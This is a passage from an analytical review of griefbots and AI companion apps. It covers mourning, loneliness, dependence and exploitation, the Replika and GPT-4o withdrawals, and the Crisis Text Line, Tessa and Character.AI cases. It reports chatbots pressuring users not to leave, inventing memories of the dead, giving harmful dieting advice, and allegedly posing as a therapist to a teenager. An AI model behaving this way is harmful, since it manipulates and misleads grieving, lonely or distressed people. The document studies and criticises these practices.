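Many approaches to grief have assumed that a mourner should eventually detach from the person who died. Continuing-bonds theory, which Dennis Klass and colleagues set out in a 1996 book, holds that a lasting emotional tie to the dead is a natural part of mourning and can help people find meaning in a loss. Grief therapists already ask clients to write letters to the dead or imagine conversations with them. On this view, a griefbot could serve a similar purpose while also replying to the mourner.

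A Character.AI user quoted in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) made a similar comparison, pointing out that people have always talked to the dead at their graves and imagined the answers. The comparison fits the talking better than the answers. A person at a graveside makes up the answers from her own memories and knows it, but a griefbot's answers can contain things that neither she nor the dead person ever thought of.

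Li and Lan describe a woman who showed an old photograph to a bot that imitated her grandmother. The bot replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman couldn't remember this, and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up. The philosopher Helena Ward calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion" in a November 2026 paper, according to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026).

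The example also weakens the most common defence of griefbots, that users know they are talking to a simulation. The woman knew this, but she still didn't know whether this particular sentence was true, and the only person who could have told her was dead.

Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, argues that a griefbot may create a "pseudo-bond". She reasons that the tie to a dead person can continue but has to change, because the physical relationship is over. She discusses an example from the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler, in which a woman called Stella tells a bot of her grandmother about her day every night. Stella finds this comforting and feels it preserves their connection. Lindemann worries that Stella comes to trust the bot to *be* her grandmother. The nightly conversations alone don't show which description is right. It would help to know whether Stella still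 brings her troubles to living people, and whether she could miss a night without distress.

Patrick Stokes and Adam Buben raise a different objection. They argue that replacing a dead person with a bot so that the loss hurts less is an injustice to the dead. This seems a fair criticism of some uses, but not of the use described by one participant in Xygkou's study, who said he used the bot to refresh his memory so that he could connect with the memory.

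The main medical worry is prolonged grief disorder, in which intense yearning for the dead person persists and disrupts daily life. According to *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, it affects about 9.8% of people after a natural death and 49% after an unnatural death, such as an accident, suicide or killing. Xygkou and colleagues found that people who had lost someone suddenly, or whose relationship with them had been difficult, were more inclined to seek a simulated conversation. If that holds more widely, griefbots will attract many of the mourners most at risk.

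A griefbot might help these people say goodbye, or it might prolong their yearning by always answering, and the interview studies can't show which is more common. One of Xygkou's participants warned that when you are actively grieving, you are "not in your right mindset" and might use a chatbot in a way that makes things worse. The chatbot's design probably matters too. Barbeau's bot was going to expire, which gave him a reason to use it sparingly, whereas a company that charges by the month earns more if the mourner never feels ready to stop.

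Lindemann proposes regulating griefbots as medical devices. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024), in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, think this is too restrictive, and too narrow because it would cover only bots intended to help with grief. They prefer clear warnings about the risks and an adults-only rule.

### Trust that someone else earned

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska explore the dangers through three invented but technically feasible products. In one story, Bianca makes a bot of her grandmother, Laura, who died seven years ago. She can't afford the subscription, so she uses a free version with occasional adverts. She calls the bot while cooking Laura's carbonara recipe, and it advises her to order carbonara from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels she has disrespected Laura's memory.

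Laura earned Bianca's trust over many years, and the company uses that trust to sell meals. Bianca's trust may well have been a considered judgement about her grandmother, but it depended on Laura's caring about her, and copying Laura's accent and typing errors doesn't reproduce that care. Customers know that an ordinary advert comes from someone selling something, whereas this one comes in a voice that Bianca associates with being loved.

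Bianca sees through the bot's remark because it is clumsy and Laura would never have said it. If the bot had recommended a brand of olive oil, Bianca might not have noticed. So a more accurate likeness may make a griefbot more dangerous as well as more comforting, unless something limits what the company can make it say.

People can reasonably extend their trust in one person to another. If a friend recommends a doctor, we may trust the doctor because our friend had some grounds for choosing them. Laura, however, never chose the company. Hollanek told the Polish news agency PAP that posthumous chatbots can speak in a person's name without their approval, and called the industry largely unregulated (Polskie Radio, 2025).

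Consent from the dead person would help, but it would not be enough. In another of the stories, a dying mother called Anna trains a bot of herself to comfort her eight-year-old son, Sam. After her death, the bot corrects him for speaking of her in the past tense and begins to describe meeting him in person. Anna approved the product but not those messages, which would presumably have horrified her. They would frighten or confuse most children, and talk of a reunion could be dangerous for a bereaved adult who was thinking about suicide.

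A recording avoids this problem because the person really said the words. A griefbot could partly avoid it by marking which parts of a reply come from the dead person's own messages and which the model wrote. Li and Lan call for research on how griefbots should signpost invented memories. Manning's participants ignored a reminder about who was speaking, so labels may not change how a conversation feels, but they could still have shown the woman with the photograph where the scarf came from.

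### Bots that end too soon or won't end

Pereira's sister Amanda read one of Barbeau's transcripts and recognised her sister's texting style. But she wondered what would happen if he lost access to the bot, and whether he would have to grieve again, "but this time with an A.I." It was a realistic worry. OpenAI reportedly cut off Project December's access to GPT-3 later, citing its safety guidelines, and the site had to suspend its service before returning with its own technology. A mourner can therefore lose a griefbot through the decision of a company that she has never dealt with. (Users of companion apps can suffer something similar after a product change.)

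In two of Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's stories, people can't get rid of the bot. Bianca can delete her account but not the bot. In the third story, a dying man, Henry, secretly makes a bot of himself for his adult children, Rebecca and Simon. Simon ignores it and receives a stream of reminders, some written by the bot. Rebecca talks to it every day until it exhausts her, then feels guilty about stopping. The company refuses to deactivate it because Henry, not his children, signed up for it.

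Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that companies retire bots in a dignified way, both on request and after long disuse, and that nobody should have to deal with a bot without agreeing to it. Automatic retirement could upset a mourner who returns after two years to find the bot gone. A warning and a chance to keep the transcripts would reduce that risk.

### What the Funeral Rule can teach

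People who arrange a funeral are often grieving and inexperienced, and have only a few days to decide, so a dishonest seller can easily overcharge them. The Funeral Rule, which the US Federal Trade Commission has enforced since 1984, protects them by limiting what funeral providers can do. Several of its requirements could plausibly be adapted for griefbots.

| What the Funeral Rule requires | A possible counterpart for griefbots |
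|---|---|
| Providers must give people an itemised price list. | Companies state the full cost, who can read the conversations and what happens if the service closes. |
| Providers must not claim that their goods or services will preserve a body indefinitely. | Companies must not suggest that the dead person is present or will always be there. |
| Providers must let people buy most items separately, and must accept a casket bought elsewhere. | Families can store recordings without buying a bot, and can take their data to another company. |
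| Providers generally need permission before they can charge for embalming. | Companies need a relative's agreement before a bot contacts them. |

The second counterpart would rule out the slogan Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska invented for Anna's bot, "Be there for your kids – even when you no longer can."

The comparison with funerals holds fairly well at the moment of sale, when both kinds of customer may be too distressed to ask the right questions. Griefbots are easier to regulate in one respect, because a law could require a waiting period before the sale. A family has to arrange a burial or cremation within days, but nobody needs a griefbot that urgently.

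Deciding what a similar rule for griefbots should cover would be harder. The Funeral Rule applies only to businesses that sell both funeral goods and funeral services, so it doesn't cover a shop that sells only caskets, or a griefbot company. A similar rule for griefbot companies wouldn't protect the many mourners who ask a general-purpose chatbot to play their mother. The Funeral Rule also protects people's money and freedom of choice rather than their mental health, so it offers little support for an age limit or clinical testing, which need separate arguments about harm.

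The comparison with funerals is weakest after the sale, because a funeral ends but a griefbot can be used to ask the family for another month's payment in the voice of the person they miss. The Funeral Rule relies heavily on telling customers the facts before they choose, but Bianca had been told about the adverts and had agreed to them. Adverts and renewal requests in a dead person's voice would probably need an outright ban, because the voice is persuasive even to people who know about them in advance.

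## Loneliness and attachment to companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer users a new relationship, whereas griefbots offer to continue an old one. Their users are often lonely. Researchers usually define loneliness as feeling isolated and short of fulfilling relationships, however active a person's social life appears. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, add that social conditions help to produce it, including cuts to mental health services and community life. Lonely people often have others around them. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 90% were lonely, yet 90% also felt they had medium or high social support.

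A suicidal crisis may pass within hours or days, but loneliness can last for years. A lonely person therefore has more time to ask whether her trust in a chatbot is sensible, and that trust is more likely to become a considered judgement than trust she gives in a crisis. But she also has more time to form a habit. Daniel, the imagined builder who talked to a chatbot most evenings and wished he could stop, had plenty of time to reflect and still had the habit.

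### What counts as dependence

Hours of use are a poor guide to dependence. A translator, for example, might keep a chatbot open all day and hardly notice if her employer switched to another one. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants' own accounts of their behavior did not fit time-based measures. The participants it classed as dependent also disagreed, on average, with the statements on a dependence scale.

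De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four signs of attachment, or an emotional bond: wanting to stay close, distress at separation, turning to the other party for comfort, and drawing on the relationship for the confidence to do other things. People show all four with a good friend. Confiding something painful isn't enough to show attachment, and Sharma and colleagues set their classifier to count it as attachment only if the user also depended emotionally on the replies or used the language of a relationship.

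A person is dependent on a chatbot when they feel unable to manage without it and find it hard to cut down, even if they get little from it or would rather stop. A woman who talks to her Replika every night, enjoys it and would grieve if it disappeared is attached to it, but she isn't dependent if she can go away for a week without it. A man who opens the app at work, gets bored within minutes and feels uneasy whenever he stays away is dependent, even if he spends less time on it than she does.

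Questionnaires rarely separate attachment from dependence cleanly. Many count distress at separation as a sign of dependence, although it is a normal part of attachment, so a higher score may only mean a stronger bond. Open distress of this kind may also be uncommon. *From Reliance to Overreliance* found it in two of 72 transcripts. In one, the user wrote, "Sometimes I feel like you don't care if I come around anymore."

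### Evidence that companions help

Talking to a chatbot can make people less lonely for a while. In an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both the chatbot group and the human group, and rose slightly among people who did nothing. It fell about half as much in the YouTube group, and that change was not statistically significant. But the YouTube group had only 37 people, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that a chatbot works better than videos.

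The researchers then ran a week-long experiment with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Each day, 314 people completed a 15-minute session with it, while 362 people in a control group only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation during a typical session. But over the week it fell at least as fast in the control group, so the relief did not build up from day to day. The researchers attribute the relief during sessions mainly to feeling heard.

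Other people may relieve loneliness better than chatbots do. De Freitas reviews a study by Li, Folk and colleagues in which daily texting with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the peer group had some face-to-face contact first, which may have helped. He also describes a more encouraging six-week trial, which he co-authored, in which students who had a companion app designed for wellness became less lonely than students without it and felt more connected to their university.

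In Maples and colleagues' survey, 30 of the 1,006 students (3%) wrote, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said it had "almost certainly" been solely responsible for preventing an attempt at least once.

People's accounts of why they are alive deserve some weight, but the survey can't be used to estimate how often Replika prevents suicide. It covered only students who had used the app for more than a month, so it missed anyone who had quit sooner or had died. The 30 reports were unprompted, so the share of people who felt this way could be higher than 3%. The survey also had no comparison group, and nobody can be sure what they would have done on a particular night without the app. Maples and colleagues warn about selection bias.

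Replika has also changed since the researchers collected their data in late 2021. At that time, it combined a language model with dialogues written by clinical psychologists, and it immediately referred users to crisis services if they typed certain words about suicide. Replika did badly in Liao and colleagues' 2026 crisis simulations, so the students' experience is weak evidence that a suicidal person can trust it now.

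### What happens over weeks and months

The best-known trial of longer use came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. Participants could talk for longer than five minutes, but they averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

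The table gives some of the estimated differences at the end of the month, after adjustment for people's scores at the start.

| Difference between participants | Who decided it | Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice instead of text | Researchers | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Neutral voice instead of text | Researchers | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | Researchers | +0.03 | −0.06 |
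| More time per day | Participant | +0.03 | +0.10 |

(The last row depends on the unit of time, so its size isn't comparable with the others.)

People who chose to talk for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. This doesn't show that the extra time caused the harm. Someone whose boyfriend left in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. The differences between the groups that the researchers assigned are better evidence of cause, and they were very small. Even these estimates may be biased, because they adjust for time spent, which the assignment itself affected (people with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text).

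Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every participant used a chatbot, so ChatGPT might not have caused the fall. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it at the end. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence could have led to trust as easily as the reverse.

A larger British trial varied how much a chatbot acts as if it wants a relationship with the user, the feature that worries critics most. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very eager-sounding about a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

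At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on average, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. A moderately warm version had the strongest effect on attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far from that level of warmth.

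Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" without "liking", which comes close to dependence as defined above. They classified 23% of participants as becoming sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less. Sorting people by small ups and downs would put some of them in this group by chance, so the 23% shouldn't be read as the share who became dependent. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this group. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11 people.

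After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People assigned to talk about their feelings had slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to talk about politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared three weeks of daily conversation with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games. According to De Freitas's review, the trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

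Evidence on effects over a year comes from surveys. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were still heavily engaged with the app spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two estimates gives $-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$. A user whose engagement was one standard deviation higher would be expected to have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through less time with others. Engagement, time with others and well-being were all measured in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may instead have withdrawn from others and turned to the app.

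None of these studies shows that a companion makes the average user lonelier. Kirk's trial gives fairly good evidence that a warm manner can make people want to come back without making them better off. A user's wish to return may therefore not mean that the app is good for her. The averages could also hide serious harm to a few people, and four weeks of short, scheduled conversations are very different from years of nightly ones.

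### When the user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) analysed three sets of real chatbot conversations in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* and found that users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of the conversations, depending on the set. To find out how companion apps respond to a goodbye, they had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the apps' replies, 200 from each app.

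Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies emotionally pressured the user to stay. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, and its replies never did this.

In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The chatbot answered each person with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants were free to leave at once.

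| Type of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average messages sent after goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 3.60 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 |
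| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 |

(A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, made up 3.2% of manipulative replies and was not part of the experiment.)

People stayed for an average of 98 seconds after the hint, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that followed the other replies. Enjoyment explained no part of either effect. About three quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" when the chatbot described grabbing their arm.

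In another experiment, people who read the pleading or restraining replies were much more inclined to give up the app, but the hint had no such effect. The hint, which kept people on the app longest, therefore did the least harm to their goodwill toward the company, and users can't easily protect themselves from pressure they don't resent.

The experiment measured only a minute or so of extra conversation with a stranger, so it doesn't show that the tactics keep people on an app for months. The audit also doesn't prove that anyone at the companies designed the replies. A language model may produce a clingy character because it learned from stories full of them. But a company can test for such replies and remove them, and Flourish shows that a companion app can do without them.

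Guilt did not influence people in the experiment, perhaps because they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. De Freitas suspects that longer relationships are different. People are inclined to look after anyone who seems distressed, so an attached user who leaves a pleading companion gives up her own comfort and also feels that she is abandoning someone. Nobody has tested this yet. If he is right, the users who trust a companion most will find its pleas hardest to ignore. A company that profits from this may be taking unfair advantage of their vulnerability.

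### What Replika and OpenAI users had trusted

Users who trust a companion usually also count on it to stay much the same. Luka's removal of sexual roleplay from Replika in February 2023 showed how little control they have over whether it does. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) uses the term "identity discontinuity" for the feeling that a companion has become someone else. Muldoon and Parke report that some users were so distraught that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted suicide prevention information.

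De Freitas and other colleagues later asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users did not expect to be much more disappointed by losing their companion than by losing a favourite app or car, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology. The only thing on the list they expected to mourn more was a pet. These were predictions, but they fit what users wrote on Reddit after the change. In Baier's terms, these users seem to have felt let down, not just disappointed.

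It is less clear whether Luka broke a promise. Sexual roleplay was a subscription feature, so users who had paid for it had an ordinary consumer complaint. Luka's slogan, "the AI companion who cares", encouraged users to expect much more than a feature, but committed the company to nothing definite. Users could reasonably feel let down by a company that had invited their attachment and then disregarded it, even if Luka had broken no explicit promise.

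When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with "no deprecation period at all", as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog. The removal upset users. One wrote in a Reddit post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, that the model "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that if the company ever withdrew the model again, "we will give plenty of notice."

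Many of the protesters had lost a tool rather than a companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found that 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Other users complained about creative work or business processes they had built around it. Users also commonly objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice, with one writing, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

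OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is probably enough for someone changing a work routine, but it seems short for a person who has relied on the model through a depression. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). That could still be several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates demand, because since August only paying subscribers had been able to choose the model.

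Before August 2025, users who assumed that GPT-4o would always be available were relying on something nobody had promised. After the promise of notice, they could reasonably expect a warning before the model was withdrawn, and they got one, but they still had no assurance that it would stay.

OpenAI may also have had good reason to retire GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing style. Some users had probably become attached to it partly because of its sycophancy. Withdrawing such a model could be in their interest and still hurt them if the company did it badly. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes research in which anxiety, stress and expressions related to suicide rose immediately after such disruptions, and several reactions were worse when users had little support during the change. Some people try to keep a companion by moving its memories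 to another service, but research reviewed in *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) found that they weren't sure it was still the same companion.

### "Cruel companionship" and the charge of paternalism

Muldoon and Parke argue that the business model of companion apps works against the people the apps claim to help. They use the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term "cruel optimism", which describes people's attachment to something that promises a better life but makes it harder to achieve. People turn to a companion app because they are lonely, but the company loses a customer if they make friends and no longer need it. The company can therefore profit from prolonging the loneliness it offers to relieve, which Muldoon and Parke call the engagement–wellbeing paradox.

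On their account, constant affirmation makes the app a person's main way of calming down, while the company can alter the companion or its price whenever it likes. Easy conversation with software may also leave people less practised at human relationships and less willing to put up with their difficulties. The changes to Replika and GPT-4o strongly support the point about the company's power. Much less evidence supports the idea that companions drive out human contact. Zhang's survey found only a weak link, and among Maples's students, about three times as many said Replika had encouraged their human relationships as said it had displaced them, though most mentioned neither.

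The incentive also depends on how a company charges. A company that sells subscriptions benefits when users stay for years, but each extra hour of conversation adds to its computing costs. With advertising, extra hours bring in more revenue. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. In the farewell study, the two apps with the highest rates of manipulation, PolyBuzz and Talkie, both carried adverts. Chai also carried adverts but had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics, so the business model doesn't fully explain the differences between apps.

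Many adult users would find this account patronising. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has defended relationships with the app, including romantic ones, as important to many users, among them people with disabilities who need a connection (her remarks appear in *Replika in the Metaverse*). A housebound man who knows he is talking to software and prefers that to a silent evening may have made a considered judgement. Muldoon and Parke would say the app can't meet his genuine emotional needs. He might answer that he is a better judge of those needs than they are, and that taking the app away wouldn't give him human company.

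Muldoon and Parke accept that the harms don't affect every user, and they direct their criticism at companies. They also doubt that knowing a companion is software protects users enough, and at least half of Maples's students regarded Replika as both software and human-like. But people also cry at films they know are fiction, and few of us think adults need protection from films. It matters more whether the man knows the facts that bear on his choice, such as that the company can change his companion overnight, or that the companion may plead with him when he tries to leave.

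Respect for adults' choices is a reason to object to that pleading. A man who types that he is going to bed has made a decision, and a company that designs replies to stop him doesn't respect it. Someone can think that adults should be free to have AI companions and still insist that companies not pressure them to keep chatting.

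## When trust is exploited: definition and documented cases

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of a person's vulnerability for one's own gain. Making money from vulnerable people isn't always exploitation, since undertakers and therapists earn their living from people in grief or distress and most treat their customers fairly. A companion app that pleads with its users to stay may be profiting from their attachment, but that is exploitation only if the gain is unfair.

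### What makes an advantage unfair

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Exploitation* (1996) shaped much of the later debate, judges unfairness mainly by the terms of the deal. In an English case of 1903, the master of a tug gave a ship in danger the choice of "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed, but the court later cut the payment to £200. On Wertheimer's view, £1,000 was unfair because nobody would have paid it in a competitive market, where other tugs were available.

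This test would work for a company that raised its subscription price once a user couldn't manage without her companion. It works less well when she gives the company her time or private messages, which have no obvious market price. A rough substitute is to ask what terms she would have accepted if she had been calm, known the facts and had somewhere else to turn.

Robert Goodin instead locates the unfairness in the relationship. In *Exploiting a Situation and Exploiting a Person* (1987), he argues that people may play for advantage in some settings, such as a poker game, but not against someone who has stopped playing for advantage, who is unfit to play, who is no match for them, or whose misfortune gives the other player the upper hand. A suicidal person who confides in a chatbot could fit all four descriptions. Trust matters in Goodin's account because a person who trusts someone has largely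 stopped guarding against them.

A therapist who charges a desperate client the same reasonable fee as everyone else gains nothing extra from the client's desperation, though Goodin's account alone might seem to imply that she is exploiting the client. The two accounts work best in combination, with a company gaining unfairly when it uses someone's trust or distress to get something that person wouldn't have given on fair terms.

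A vulnerability can be brief and still be exploited. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, quote the philosopher Joel Feinberg on the exploitation of short-lived states of mind, "such as particular states of joy or grief, anger or love". They add that a user who had no vulnerability when she signed up can develop one through her conversations with the chatbot. The company may therefore help to create the dependence from which it later profits.

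### Manipulation, negligence and betrayal

Exploitation often occurs together with other wrongs. The imagined case of Daniel, the builder whose chatbot urged him to phone his brother, can help to distinguish exploitation from the others.

| Wrong | What makes it wrong | How it could happen to Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Unfair gain from someone's vulnerability | The company notices how much he needs the chatbot and triples his subscription. |
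| Manipulation | Influence that bypasses or subverts reasoning | The chatbot falsely tells him that his brother is tired of hearing from him. |
| Negligence | Failure to take reasonable care | The company never tests how the chatbot replies to suicidal users. |
| Betrayal | Breaking faith with someone who trusted you | The company promises that nobody will read his messages, then lets its staff read them. |

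Any of these can happen without the others. The tug's master exploited the ship without manipulating anyone, because he stated his price openly. A chatbot that invented a story to make Daniel phone his brother would be manipulating him, but nobody would gain except perhaps Daniel. A company's negligence may even lose it money.

### Whether the victim can benefit

The ship's owners were much better off paying £1,000 than losing the ship, but the tug's master still took unfair advantage of them. Wertheimer calls such cases mutually advantageous exploitation. A chatbot could therefore help save Daniel's life one night, and its company could still exploit him the following week. The surveys of people in crisis suggest that most users feel helped, but this doesn't rule out exploitation.

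This raises a puzzle that Wertheimer also discusses. If a company may choose not to offer a chatbot at all, and users prefer an unfair deal to none, it is hard to see how offering the deal could be worse than offering nothing. One answer is that a company is free to stay out of the business, but once it enters, it takes on duties to the people who come to depend on it. This fits Goodin's broader view that we have special duties to those who are vulnerable to our actions. It also suggests that Daniel is entitled to complain if he got less than the company owed him, even if he got more than he would have had without the chatbot.

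### Whether exploitation needs intent

The tug's master knew what he was doing, but a chatbot may learn to keep distressed people talking without anyone having decided that it should. This could happen because developers train models on replies that people rated highly, and lonely or frightened people may rate reassurance highly. Teo and colleagues point out that users supply much of this feedback, which makes it harder to hold the developer alone responsible. They also note that theories of manipulation usually require a bad intention, which a language model may not have.

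The company is the one that gains, however, so what it knows matters more than the model's lack of intentions. Suppose a fault in a bank's software overcharges bereaved customers, who rarely check their statements. At first this is a mistake, and perhaps negligence. If the bank finds the fault and keeps the money, it is exploiting them, even though it never planned to. Likewise, a company exploits its users if it learns that a habit trained into its chatbot turns their distress into revenue and then leaves that habit in place.

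A company could try to avoid this charge by not looking for harmful patterns, so the standard should include what it could easily have found out, especially when it already measures how long people stay. The farewell study found manipulative replies with a fairly simple test that companies could have run themselves. Until a company knows or should know about a pattern, "harmful" is a fairer word for it than "exploitative".

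### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Two older cases involve nonprofit organisations, and the main facts are not in dispute. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer people in crisis by text message. In 2018 it helped launch Loris, a for-profit company that sells customer-service software, and it gave Loris anonymised data from its crisis conversations. It also had a financial stake in the company. After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, Crisis Text Line at first defended it, pointing out that the data was anonymised and that texters had agreed to its terms of service. Within days it stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete what it had received.

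The people who texted were vulnerable, and the gain came from their vulnerability, since the data was valuable because it recorded volunteers calming people in distress. Whether the gain was unfair depends on the consent. Someone who has just texted a helpline because she wants to die is in no condition to study a long legal document, and refusing the terms would have meant giving up the help. Many texters might have agreed if the charity had asked them a week later, particularly if the money supported the service, but it didn't ask them then and had no good reason to assume they would agree.

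This looks like mild exploitation. Most of the people who texted probably benefited, no texter is known to have been harmed through Loris, and the charity's purpose was good. These facts make the wrong less serious but don't remove it, because texters trusted Crisis Text Line with their troubles to get help, and it used them as a source of data.

### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), another American nonprofit, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. In 2023, shortly after its staff voted to form a union, NEDA announced that it would close the helpline, but it planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa. NEDA said that Tessa was a separate programme and not a replacement. At the end of May, just before the helpline was due to close, an activist published replies she had received from Tessa, which contained the kind of dieting advice that can worsen an eating disorder.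 NEDA took the chatbot down.

Researchers designed Tessa to follow a script, and a randomised trial found that the scripted version reduced concerns about weight and shape among women at risk. Cass, the company that ran the software, later added a feature that generated its own answers. NPR reported that NEDA said it had not known about the change. So even a careful user who had read the trial would have had good evidence only about an earlier version of the chatbot.

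People who came to Tessa through NEDA probably trusted it because of the work of the helpline's staff and volunteers. In Baier's terms, NEDA let these people down, and those who had relied on the helpline could reasonably call its closure a betrayal. Griefbots similarly attract trust that a dead person earned.

It is much less clear that NEDA exploited anyone. Closing the helpline may have saved it money or trouble with the union, but those savings didn't depend on distressed people trusting Tessa. Tessa's bad dieting advice embarrassed NEDA and brought it no benefit. Negligence by NEDA, Cass or both fits better, since somebody should have checked what the new feature would say to people with eating disorders.

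### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

The facts of the American lawsuits are much more disputed. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, she alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to seem human, win children's trust and displace their real relationships. She said that chatbots had engaged her son in sexual roleplay, and that one had posed as a licensed psychotherapist. By her account, when he confided suicidal thoughts, no chatbot told him that it wasn't human or that he should talk to a person.

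Character.AI's defence, quoted in a presentation from George Mason University (2026), relied mostly on legal arguments. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, barred the suit because users have a right to receive what its chatbots write. It also argued that product liability law doesn't apply to its app because the app is a service, and that Garcia had not identified any duty the company owed.

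In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so her ruling doesn't establish that they are true. She accepted that the company could assert its users' free-speech rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than ideas it expressed, a distinction quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025).

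Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had reported dangers in the model that she said Character.AI was built on. The judge held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. On this reasoning, a court can infer what a company knew from its internal reports, without evidence that anyone intended to hurt a child.

If Garcia's account is right, the case meets all three conditions. A struggling 14-year-old is vulnerable, and the company gained a fee, hours of use and, according to Garcia, private conversations on which to train its models. Posing as his therapist and lover would be an unfair way to get them. The connection between the gain and his vulnerability is the weakest part of the argument, because a cheerful teenager would have paid the same fee. Garcia claims that the company set out to capture children's emotional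 dependence. A court could have tested that claim by examining the company's records.

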